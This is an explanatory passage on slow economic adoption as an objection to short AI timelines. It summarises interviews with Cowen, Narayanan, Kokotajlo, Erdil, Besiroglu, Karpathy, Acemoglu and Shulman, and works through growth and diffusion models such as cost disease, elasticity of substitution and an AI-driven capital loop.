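# Slow economic adoption as an objection in interviews about AI timelines

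## What the objection says and the terms it uses

Slow economic adoption is a standard objection to short AI timelines, which are forecasts that artificial intelligence will transform the world within a few years. People who raise it argue that even a very capable system would change the economy gradually, because firms, regulators and the public take years or decades to change how they work. Opponents reply that sufficiently capable AI would avoid most of these delays, or that AI companies could automate their own research first and the rest of the economy could catch up later. From late 2024 to 2026, the two sides argued largely in long podcast interviews and debates, and they sometimes used the same words to mean different things.

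One of the clearest exchanges is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economist Tyler Cowen at the Progress Conference in 2024, released in January 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast as *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans* (2025). Patel asked why AI would not bring explosive growth of 20 per cent a year or more. Cowen thought more highly of AI than he had a year earlier, found OpenAI's o1 model very impressive, and would not have been shocked to see a model regularly beat human experts at economics questions within three years. But he estimated that government, healthcare, education and the nonprofit sector make up about half of the US economy, and guessed that replacing the organisations there that fail to use AI would take some 30 years. He expected AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point.

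Patel agreed about the progress but could not see why the economy should lag so far behind it. Late in the conversation he returned to the point and admitted that the words "diffusion" and "bottlenecks" brought nothing concrete to mind. Cowen replied that people in the Bay Area overvalue intelligence, and that experts think "tech diffusion is universally pretty slow". Patel's complaint was fair, and answering it requires defining those terms.

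### Diffusion and its stages

Diffusion is the spread of a new technology through firms, households and public bodies until it changes how they work. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but "deployment is not diffusion", as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They look at how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to one on any given day. The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it has a large effect on the economy.

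Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a technology reaches the economy into invention, products, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that runs on it is a product. Diffusion begins when law firms take up the tool, and it covers the last two stages. In early adoption, individual lawyers learn to use the tool in their existing work. Adaptation is harder and is the slowest stage, because people must rebuild organisations, jobs, laws and business models around the technology. For a law firm, that might mean giving up the billable hour. The usual historical example is factories, which took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

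A bottleneck is the slowest or scarcest part of a process, and it limits the speed of the whole however fast the other parts become. Suppose a contract takes two days to draft and the client then takes 28 days to approve it. Software that drafts in seconds cuts the total from 30 days to 28. Most arguments for a long lag rely on a bottleneck like this, with regulators, committees or voters in place of the client.

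### How capable is "capable"?

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Speakers set different thresholds for it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggests the complete automation of 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from both camps published in Asterisk, uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper.

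Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even if only slightly. He was debating Narayanan on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). Narayanan doubted that superintelligence, under some definitions, would ever exist.

Two further terms partly imply an answer to the adoption question. A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can take over a remote employee's job without the firm redesigning its work. On-the-job learning, also called continual learning, means getting better at a particular job by doing it. An agent that fit both descriptions would require little adaptation from its employer, and adaptation is supposed to cause most of the lag. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had something like this in mind when he told Patel to think of an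 agent as "almost like an employee or an intern". Willison (2025) highlighted the remark because many software developers use "agent" for much simpler programs. Guests have therefore already assumed a fairly short lag if by "AGI" they mean something like a new colleague, but not if they mean a model that passes every exam.

The economic term "transformative" is also ambiguous. Transformative impact means a change in the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, often measured as growth far above the usual 2 to 3 per cent a year. At the usual rate, an economy doubles in 23 to 35 years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a start-up that aims to automate all work, expect explosive growth. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) describes this as an economy that doubles every year or two, which means growth of 41 to 100 per cent a year. Cowen also told Patel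 that AI would "transform the entire world", but his forecast is not transformative by the growth measure. He meant an extra half-point of growth compounding over 30 or 40 years, which people would hardly notice in any single year.

### Three claims under one word

Speakers use "diffusion" for at least three different claims, and one can accept any of them without accepting the rest.

The *delay claim* is the forecast that the economy will still need years or decades to change after AI able to transform it arrives. Cowen makes this claim, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology that will change society over decades, as electricity did, and can stay under human control. They stress that their slow timeline does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it.

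The *present-day claim* is that today's models could already do much more than anyone gets out of them, and that slow adoption is the reason. Narayanan came close to making it in the Bankless debate, when he said that workflows had changed much more slowly since ChatGPT than people first predicted. Kokotajlo accepted much of it, and listed time lags among the reasons for the gap between what AI systems can do and what they have changed. Patel rejects it. In his December essay he calls economic diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. He put this charge to Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that diffusion is very real, but that he did not believe AGI already existed and lacked only customers.

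The *feedback claim* is that slow deployment also slows progress in AI capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. In their joint essay, he and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to strong AGI. They think no laboratory will build it by scaling up language models, because it needs a feedback loop with the real world.

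The feedback claim also has a financial version. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic must commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and that a company which overestimates its revenue growth by a year can go bankrupt. If slow adoption reduces revenue, and therefore computing power, it should hold research back to some extent. Kokotajlo's scenario mostly avoids this constraint through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The decisive progress happens inside the AI companies, while the economy outside changes little.

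The speakers combine these claims differently. Cowen makes the delay claim but does not make the feedback claim in his talk with Patel. He expects the models to improve quickly and the world to respond slowly. Kokotajlo accepts much of the present-day claim but denies that superintelligence would face a delay of decades. Patel denies the present-day claim and thinks real AGI would spread very quickly.

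The separation also affects what counts as evidence. Slow adoption today suggests that AGI would spread slowly only if the present-day claim is true. If Patel is right that firms hold back because the models cannot do the job, then today's slow adoption reflects the models' shortcomings and is weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt a system without them. Likewise, the fact that millions of people signed up for a chatbot does not show that hospitals or courts would quickly rebuild their work around a better one.

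### Capability date plus lag

About half an hour into the Bankless debate, after one of the hosts had complained that he could not find the line between the guests, Kokotajlo found it. Perhaps, he suggested, Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon, and *separately* believed that it would not transform the economy quickly even if it came. Narayanan agreed. Their disagreement therefore had two parts, which add up:

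date of impact = date of capability + lag

Kokotajlo put the lag after superintelligence at about one year, as opposed to about 20. People who compare timelines usually compare only the time until superintelligence and leave out the lag, so they can get the order in which guests expect the economic effects wrong.

For example, Guest A might expect AGI in 2028 and a 30-year adoption lag, while Guest B expects AGI in 2045 and a two-year lag.

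| | Date of capability | Lag | Date of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest A | 2028 | 30 years | 2058 |
| Guest B | 2045 | 2 years | 2047 |

Guest B expects AGI 17 years later than Guest A but the transformation 11 years earlier. Neither row is anyone's actual forecast, but Cowen resembles Guest A and Erdil resembles Guest B. When Patel asked Erdil when a drop-in remote worker would arrive, he said around 2045, meaning an agent able to do "literally everything" people do remotely. Besiroglu would shorten that by about five years, or 20 per cent. The episode's title, with AGI "still 30 years away", makes the pair sound like sceptics and somewhat overstates Erdil's timeline, since 2045 was then 20 years off. They are among the most bullish guests Patel has had on whether AI will transform the economy.

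Adding the adoption lag to the capability date is a simplification, because it treats the two as independent. If capable AI can speed up its own adoption, the lag shrinks as capability grows, and a 30-year lag measured on older technologies is the wrong number to add. If the feedback claim is right, slow adoption today also delays the capability date. Much of the argument in the interviews is about these two effects.

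### The adoption curve

A lag also makes it sound as if nothing happens for years and then everything does. Scholars of diffusion usually draw an S-shaped curve instead: a slow start among enthusiasts, a steep middle, and a slow finish among the reluctant. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve,

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where s is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which that share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. To find how long the steep part lasts, rearrange the formula to k(t − t0) = ln(s/(1 − s)). At s = 90 per cent the right-hand side is ln 9, about 2.2, and at s = 10 per cent it is about −2.2. The difference is 4.4, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/k years. With k = 0.15 that is 29 years. With k = 1.5 it is three.

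The same formula converts k into a lag. If 1 per cent of eventual adopters have adopted the capability in the year it arrives, and the impact counts as large once half have, the lag is about 4.6/k years, or 31 years at the slow speed and three at the fast one. These are close to the lags of Guest A and Guest B, so a good deal of their disagreement can be restated as one about k. Cowen thinks people set the speed of adoption and will not change much. Patel and Kokotajlo think older technologies are a poor guide to how fast a system would spread if it could do what a skilled newcomer does.

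Fitting such a curve to early data is unreliable because the data don't show where the curve will flatten. Near the bottom, a logistic curve looks like exponential growth, increasing by about 16 per cent a year at k = 0.15 and multiplying by about four and a half each year at k = 1.5. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They argue that the chart captures curious early users, and a year later the count had apparently only doubled. Such a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that adoption is near its ceiling, because one group may have finished adopting while a slower group was just starting.

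The choice of what to count matters as much. Narayanan's slides compare a headline figure, that 40 per cent of US adults use generative AI, with an estimate that it assists only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Adoption appears to be in the steep middle of the curve by the first measure and at its very beginning by the second. The formula also holds k fixed while the product spreads, which is a particular difficulty for a technology that improves every few months. A model that firms try reluctantly one year may be more useful to them the next.

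### The interviews

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had met before Bankless, on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Kapoor later argued Narayanan's side against Kokotajlo on stage, in The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3*. Erdil and Barnett (2025) aired the disagreement within one research group, Epoch AI, in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*. Some speakers also made their case in writing, including Cowen (2025) in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*.

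The dispute only partly divides economists from technologists, though it is often cast that way. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) still found the two groups far apart in August of that year. But *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) profiles Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist now leading research at Anthropic, who warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the dispute, are computer scientists.

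| Published | Guests | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan | Undark |
| 9 January 2025 | Tyler Cowen | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 28 March 2025 | Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett | Epoch After Hours |
| 17 April 2025 | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 4 June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan | Bankless |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | Dwarkesh Podcast |
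| 13 February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Dwarkesh Podcast |

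## The economists' case that slow sectors hold back growth

Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth rests on three premises. The first is that about half of the US economy will use AI badly, and the second is that replacing the organisations there will take some 30 years. The third is that as intelligence becomes plentiful, the other inputs to production become the constraint, so each further addition of intelligence is worth less. None of these premises depends on doubts about the technology. When Cowen wrote up the argument in February 2025, he described his optimism about the models as the weighted average of the views he hears, often from people in the field.

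### What a slow half of the economy implies

Cowen told Patel that his figures were guesses: 18 per cent of the economy for government consumption, almost 20 for healthcare, 6 or 7 for education, and an unknown amount for nonprofits. The categories overlap, since a public school belongs to both government and education, and many American hospitals are nonprofits. In a 2026 interview that the AI company Sana published as *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he told its founder, Joel Hellermark, that the total was 40 to 50 per cent. The argument depends little on the exact share.

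An economy's growth rate is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by size. If the slow half of the economy keeps growing at 2 per cent, the other half must grow at 38 per cent for the whole to reach the 20 per cent Patel asked about. Cowen is surely right that this would be hard to achieve.

The same arithmetic does not produce Cowen's half a point, though. If the fast half sped up from 2 to 12 per cent, the whole economy would grow at 7 per cent. To keep the overall gain down to half a point, the fast half, which includes software, finance and manufacturing, can speed up by only one point. So the first two premises make Patel's number hard to reach for a generation, but they also allow growth far above Cowen's number, and his estimate therefore depends on the third premise.

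The 30-year figure needs support too, and Cowen mostly offered an anecdote. He invited Patel to sit in on the committee that plans the use of AI in the curriculum at a mid-tier state university, and said it would write a report that sounded like GPT-4. This explains well why an existing university would be slow. But the 30-year figure is a claim about how long a slow university can survive faster competitors. Cowen addressed that only by telling Hellermark that start-ups would often have to displace the incumbents, which "can take a generation".

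### Cost disease

Cowen draws first on the theory of cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians about half an hour, as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers have become far more productive since then, and their wages have risen to match. Concert promoters must offer musicians comparable pay or lose them to other work, so concerts grow more expensive. Sectors that improve slowly therefore take up a growing share of spending and drag down average productivity growth.

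Suppose an economy produces software and care, with half its workers in each. Productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in software and not at all in care, and people always want the two in the same proportion. At the start, the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year. But to keep the proportion fixed, workers have to move from software to care. After ten years, 72 per cent of them work in care and growth is down to 2.8 per cent. After 30 years, 95 per cent work in care and growth is about half a per cent, even though productivity in software is still growing by 10 per cent a year.

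Cowen expects AI to strengthen this effect, because as AI improves, the sectors that use it poorly will make up a larger share of the economy. He told Hellermark that healthcare could grow to 30 or 40 per cent of GDP. Some of AI's most valuable uses would then be in the sector with the worst bottlenecks, and measured growth might not be very high.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's wage rises because barbers could take other jobs. With AI, he argued, every barbershop and restaurant could have 1,000 times the workers. This is a fair reading of the textbook story, since haircuts would have no cost disease if AI could cut hair.

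Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general pattern. If one of five inputs to production becomes abundant, the other four limit output, and each addition to the first is worth less. A barbershop with three chairs gains little from having 1,000 barbers. Patel would reply that the extra workers could also build chairs, which is roughly the argument Erdil and Besiroglu make.

### The weakest-link formula

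Economists have a standard formula for this disagreement. Let X be what AI supplies and Z everything it does not, and give each equal weight. Output is

Y = (0.5X^r + 0.5Z^r)^(1/r)

where r measures how easily one can stand in for the other. Start with X = Z = 1, so that Y is also 1, and then raise X a hundredfold.

With r = −1, the two are poor substitutes. X^r falls to 0.01 and Z^r stays at 1, so the average is 0.505 and Y = 1/0.505 = 1.98. Further increases in X hardly help, because even an infinite X would only reduce its term to zero, leaving Y = 1/0.5 = 2. The software-and-care economy follows the same formula, so its output can at most double too. With r = 0.5, the two replace each other easily. X^r is 10, the average is 5.5, and Y is 5.5 squared, or about 30.

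Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), instead of r. A low σ means the inputs are poor substitutes.

| σ | r | Output when X = 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | no limit |

Two people can therefore agree about how capable AI will be and still disagree about output by a factor of more than 20. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take these weak links.

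Cowen bases his version of the argument on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines how well the whole group performs. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Cowen prefers an example from basketball, where opponents keep shooting over the weakest defender. He thinks people will soon be the weakest members of any team that includes AI, so most of AI's extra intelligence will be wasted when it works with them.

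Hellermark suggested to Cowen that firms might respond by taking people out of the work. Cowen agreed that some sectors would run on AI alone, but "not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years". He thought call centres would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but they are a small part of most economies.

### What economists know about substitution

The best evidence on σ comes from the Stanford economists Charles "Chad" Jones, whose talk Patel and Cowen had discussed on stage, and Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they assume a value of 0.3. They cite estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for how easily capital replaces labour, and argue that tasks must replace one another less easily than that. Across that range, the ceiling in the table rises from 1.35 to 5, so even economists who accept weak links can disagree widely about how high it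 is.

They also look at what happened when computing became almost free. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as the price fell. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0.

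For AI, the obvious reply is that earlier computers could not take over most of what people did. Jones and Tonetti's model supports Patel more than it first appears to. In the model, a machine can completely replace a worker within any one task, and weak links arise only between tasks. A more capable AI therefore both increases X and moves tasks out of Z. My formula above holds the weights at one half, but the dispute is partly about how small Z can become.

 

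The size of Z matters a great deal. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work. If AI did all cognitive work in unlimited quantity, output would rise by about 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, the figure that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes from Jones. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. If machines took over 95 per cent of all tasks, including physical ones, output would be 3.6 times higher at σ = 0.3, and the remaining 5 per cent would still cap it until machines could do those tasks too.

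Jones and Tonetti then let automation proceed over time and feed back into research. If automation continues at its pace in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been on the old trend. Cowen's half a point would give about 19 per cent over 35 years, so his forecast is more optimistic than this scenario. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

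In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the fast scenario too slow and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. In this model, weak links delay explosive growth but prevent it only if some are permanent.

### Geniuses, population and China

Patel had several further objections, and Cowen's answers vary in quality.

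The economist Alex Tabarrok had pointed out that if one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has only about 164,000 of them. Patel asked Cowen what would happen with a thousand times as many. Cowen thought little would change, because people with higher IQs earn only slightly more and success takes a rare combination of traits, including determination. But wages are a poor measure of a discovery's value, since an inventor usually collects a small part of it. And when Patel suggested that AI systems would be conscientious as well as clever, Cowen agreed. That leaves the obstacles outside the AI, such as energy, regulation and people who don't want their world to change.

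His best example of these is clean water. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks a reliable supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce and the know-how has existed for decades.

Patel also used Jones's growth models as a counterargument. In these models, ideas come from people, so a tenfold increase in population would produce explosive growth, and AI workers might count as population. Cowen called the model "far too much a one-factor model". He said that Renaissance Florence had perhaps 60,000 people and that what mattered was how much went right at the top. He was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate.

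Patel asked whether a world with a tenth as many people could have reached today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, and explained that shrinking does more harm than growing does good, as when companies implode after losing too many staff. That explanation is about losing people suddenly, whereas Patel had asked about a world that never had them. By answering no, Cowen seems to concede that population size matters a good deal.

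Cowen did better in the exchange about China. Patel pointed to decades of 10 per cent growth after Deng Xiaoping's reforms and asked where the bottlenecks had been. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 a head and is still a middle-income country. In catch-up growth of this kind, a poor country can copy factories, machines and management from richer ones, but the richest countries have nobody to copy. Patel answered that people in the future may look back on us as we look back on China when it was poor.

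China's record weakens one part of Cowen's case. Its officials, energy supply and working habits changed quickly enough to allow 10 per cent growth, so none of them imposes a fixed limit near 2 per cent. But China was catching up with richer economies, and its record doesn't show whether AI could give a frontier economy an equivalent backlog to work through.

### Interest rates and experts

Cowen also pointed to markets, telling Patel that real interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal". The reasoning is that if traders foresaw explosive growth, interest rates should already have risen. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow and build, both of which push rates up.

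This is decent evidence about when traders expect a transformation, but it cannot isolate the adoption lag. Rates would be normal whether traders expected AGI in 2028 and a 30-year lag or AGI in 2060 and no lag. Share prices have a further problem. Cowen himself said later in the conversation that he suspects private investors will capture much of the gain before the public can buy in.

He also appealed to expertise. He said most economists are "out to lunch" about strong AI, so he trusts the AI experts on that subject. But he thinks the AI experts are "basically totally wrong" about how new technologies spread, and he defers to the people who study diffusion instead. He therefore expects amazing results in the long run and a tough slog until then.

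The two halves of the rule are hard to combine, because a growth forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks AI will be able to do. If most economists underrate AI, as Cowen says, then their forecasts describe the effects of a weaker technology than the one AI researchers expect, and one cannot simply apply them to the stronger one. Scholars of diffusion have the same difficulty, because they have studied technologies like electricity and computers. People had to install those and learn to use them, and no past technology could do much of that work for them.

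Applying the rule better would mean consulting growth economists who take strong AI seriously, such as Jones. Cowen cited him as an expert who does not predict very rapid growth, then rejected his model a minute later. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. That supports Cowen on the next decade or so, but it does not support half a percentage point as a long-run figure. Jones's scenarios with Tonetti range from well below that figure to far above it.

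### Where half a point comes from

Cowen calls the number "very much a guess". An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 16 per cent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been (1.005^30 = 1.16), and 22 per cent larger after 40. At 2.5 per cent growth, the United States would reach in 30 years the size it would take about 37 years to reach at 2 per cent. That is a very large amount of money, but it falls well short of the transformed world Cowen predicted to Patel.

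Cowen told Hellermark that GDP measures new things badly. If someone cures pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure falls from infinity to a finite amount, and no statistician knows how to include that in a growth rate. Cowen's forecast therefore allows for much more change than his growth figure reflects. This also makes the forecast harder to test, because a disappointing growth figure would not be evidence against the transformation.

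His precedent for the number is the period from 1995 to 1998, when better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He acknowledged to Hellermark that AI is much better than the software of the 1990s, but said that human adoption is the bottleneck, so "we're stuck at 0.5%, give or take". In July 2026, interviewing the economist Daron Acemoglu in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said he would be shocked if AI did not do at least as much as the 1990s boom. He was now treating half a point as a minimum, which the precedent supports better, because the gain from a weaker technology tells us little about the most that a stronger one could add.

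Cowen told Hellermark that he would raise his estimate immediately if highly inefficient institutions eagerly adopted AI and worked as hard as they could to integrate it. He sees no logical barrier to this but thinks it is very unlikely.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects much less growth from AI than Cowen does. His estimate appears in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated as a working paper in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem that, for small changes, the gain in an economy's productivity equals the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. He used the following numbers.

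- AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, measured by their share of the economy.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI on about 23 per cent of those within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of tasks.
- On each of these, AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs, the average from two experiments with early language models.
- Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving per task is about 14.4 per cent.

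Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, contrasts this with the much larger forecasts of many other academic economists.

Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs to Acemoglu's multiplication and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure. With Acemoglu's saving per task, growth would rise by Cowen's half a point only if AI were worth using on about 35 per cent of tasks within the decade, instead of 4.6 per cent. Whether that is plausible depends mainly on the second and third inputs, and both reflect what AI could do in about 2023. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster science, because it counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work.

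When Cowen asked Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler in July 2026 whether he wanted to revise the estimate, Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected, he said, but the applications that firms need in order to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". AI agents might change that. He said it would be a game-changer if small and medium-sized firms could buy many ready-made applications within two or three years, but he still expected adoption to be somewhat slow.

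The 1990s boom did not change his mind. He pointed out that firms had been making the investments behind it for 20 years, and that growth from about 1980 to 2008 was unremarkable overall. He expects the decade to 2034 to look similar, with one or two very good years. He said an extra half a percentage point of growth would be "an amazing thing" and wished he could predict it.

### Karpathy and the 2 per cent trend

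In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who is not an economist, gave Patel a flatter growth forecast than Cowen's. He had tried to find AI in the GDP figures and could not, and he could not find computers or mobile phones there either. Those technologies had spread so gradually that their effects averaged out into the same exponential curve. He expects AI to do the same, so that growth stays at about 2 per cent even as AI systems help to build their successors. In his view, people have been automating work and improving their own tools for centuries, and an intelligence explosion has been under way all along.

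The historical part of this argument is sound. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep up that pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. Yet in their model growth rises for at least the next 50 years, even though they assume that weak links strongly limit growth and fitted the model to this same steady history.

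Patel objected that 2 per cent growth is fairly recent. He said the rate was perhaps 0.2 per cent before the Industrial Revolution, and that no single invention caused the change. He expects another jump because AGI would be "labor itself", equivalent to billions of extra people who start companies and find their own place in the economy, as a skilled immigrant does. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, and had taken over many jobs without changing the growth trend. He doubted the quality of the records from before the Industrial Revolution, and said he was willing to be persuaded either way.

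Karpathy did not accept that a fully general human "in a box" would suddenly arrive. He expects AI to do some things and fail at others while society absorbs it gradually. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this position indefensible, partly because it denies the premise of AGI. Mowshowitz seems right about the premise. When Patel asked what would happen if AI could replace a human worker entirely, Karpathy mostly answered that it would not arrive in that form. His prediction of steady 2 per cent growth is therefore largely a forecast about AI's capability, whereas Cowen expects slow growth even with very capable AI.

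## The reply that a large AI workforce would speed up growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to improve more slowly than Cowen does, but they expect far faster economic growth once it has advanced enough. They explained this view to Patel in April 2025, just after leaving the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up in which Patel had invested. They expect AI to be able to do all remote work between about 2040 and 2045, and forecast that the economy will then grow by at least 30 per cent a year. At that rate it would double in a little over two and a half years, though a rough calculation by Besiroglu puts the doubling time at about one year.

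They arrived at their late date by counting capabilities. Over the previous decade, AI had mastered games, then language, then reasoning, or about one major capability for every thousandfold increase in computing power. It still lacked others, such as acting independently over long periods. They thought computing power could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. This argument does not depend on how quickly firms would adopt a finished system.

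### The growth loop

Economies grow slowly today, Erdil argues, because they cannot build people. A country can double its machines in a few years, but if its workforce stays the same size, each new machine adds less than the last. AI that could replace a worker would remove this limit, because investors could then buy more labour just as they buy more machines. The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems do the work of employees, at first on computers and later through robots.
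2. They earn more than they cost to run.
3. Their owners spend the surplus on more chips, robots, factories and power stations.
4. The new chips and robots are additional workers, so output rises and the loop repeats.

The reply depends on labour and capital growing together. Erdil told Patel that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capital by about 0.3 per cent. On those figures, an economy with 1,000 times the capital and the same workforce would produce only about 8 times as much (1,000^0.3). With 1,000 times as much of both, it would produce about 500 times as much (1,000^0.9). Erdil also uses this point to distinguish AI from China's boom, in which capital grew enormously but the workforce did not.

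Cowen's argument relies on the premise that once intelligence is plentiful, other inputs hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that adding intelligence alone would soon lead to shortages of the other inputs, but they deny that these would stay scarce, since AI workers would also build the robots and power stations. They also share Cowen's opinion that people in the Bay Area overvalue intelligence. When Erdil debated Matthew Barnett on Epoch AI's podcast in March 2025, Barnett said that most of AI's value would come from "very ordinary labor tasks", not from a country of geniuses, and Erdil agreed.

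### How fast the loop could turn

Besiroglu's estimate of a one-year doubling time starts from a single chip, Nvidia's H100. It costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is close to one estimate for the human brain. If the chip could run software as good as the brain's, its work could bring in an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, enough to cover its price in four to seven months.

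That wage reflects how scarce workers are today, and the loop would make them plentiful. On Erdil's figures, the wage would fall by 60 per cent if the supply of labour grew tenfold before the rest of the economy's capital caught up. A chip earning $75,000 a year would then earn $30,000 and take a year to pay for itself. After a hundredfold increase it would earn about $12,000 and take two and a half years, so the loop can run only as fast as the slowest kind of capital grows.

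In June 2024, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, went through the kinds of capital one by one in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thinks the economy could eventually double in months.

| What the loop must copy | Shulman's payback estimate | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 300 hours of work at $100 an hour | Rapid expansion means paying for chip factories much sooner |
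| Industrial robots | Under a year, if one replaces several workers | Needs much better control software |
| Solar panels | About two thirds of a year in sunny places | Rapid expansion means building panel factories first |

The extra cost of chip factories is large but not prohibitive. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have had to charge about two and a half times as much. The solar figure is weaker evidence because it measures only how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it, and leaves out the labour, land and power lines.

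Shulman also pointed out that Tesla and Amazon had grown by 30 to 50 per cent a year while building factories and warehouses. The host, Rob Wiblin, was not sure how persuasive this was, since a fast-growing company can get workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, but a whole economy has nowhere else to get them. This is also a good objection to Besiroglu's calculation, because a chip may pay for itself in months by using an existing power grid and serving existing customers, and the grid and the customer base would have to double as well. Shulman answered that Tesla bought so many of the world's batteries that its suppliers had to build new capacity. This shows that one supply chain can grow very quickly, but not that all of them can at once.

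Shulman conceded that one input, calendar time, might limit the loop, because a crystal takes a certain number of days to grow and some experiments take years. He had looked for a process slow enough to stop fast growth and had not found a good candidate. Barnett, who is closer to this camp than to Cowen's, was more cautious. He was 70 to 80 per cent sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would produce 30 per cent annual growth.

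### How much the slow sectors could hold back

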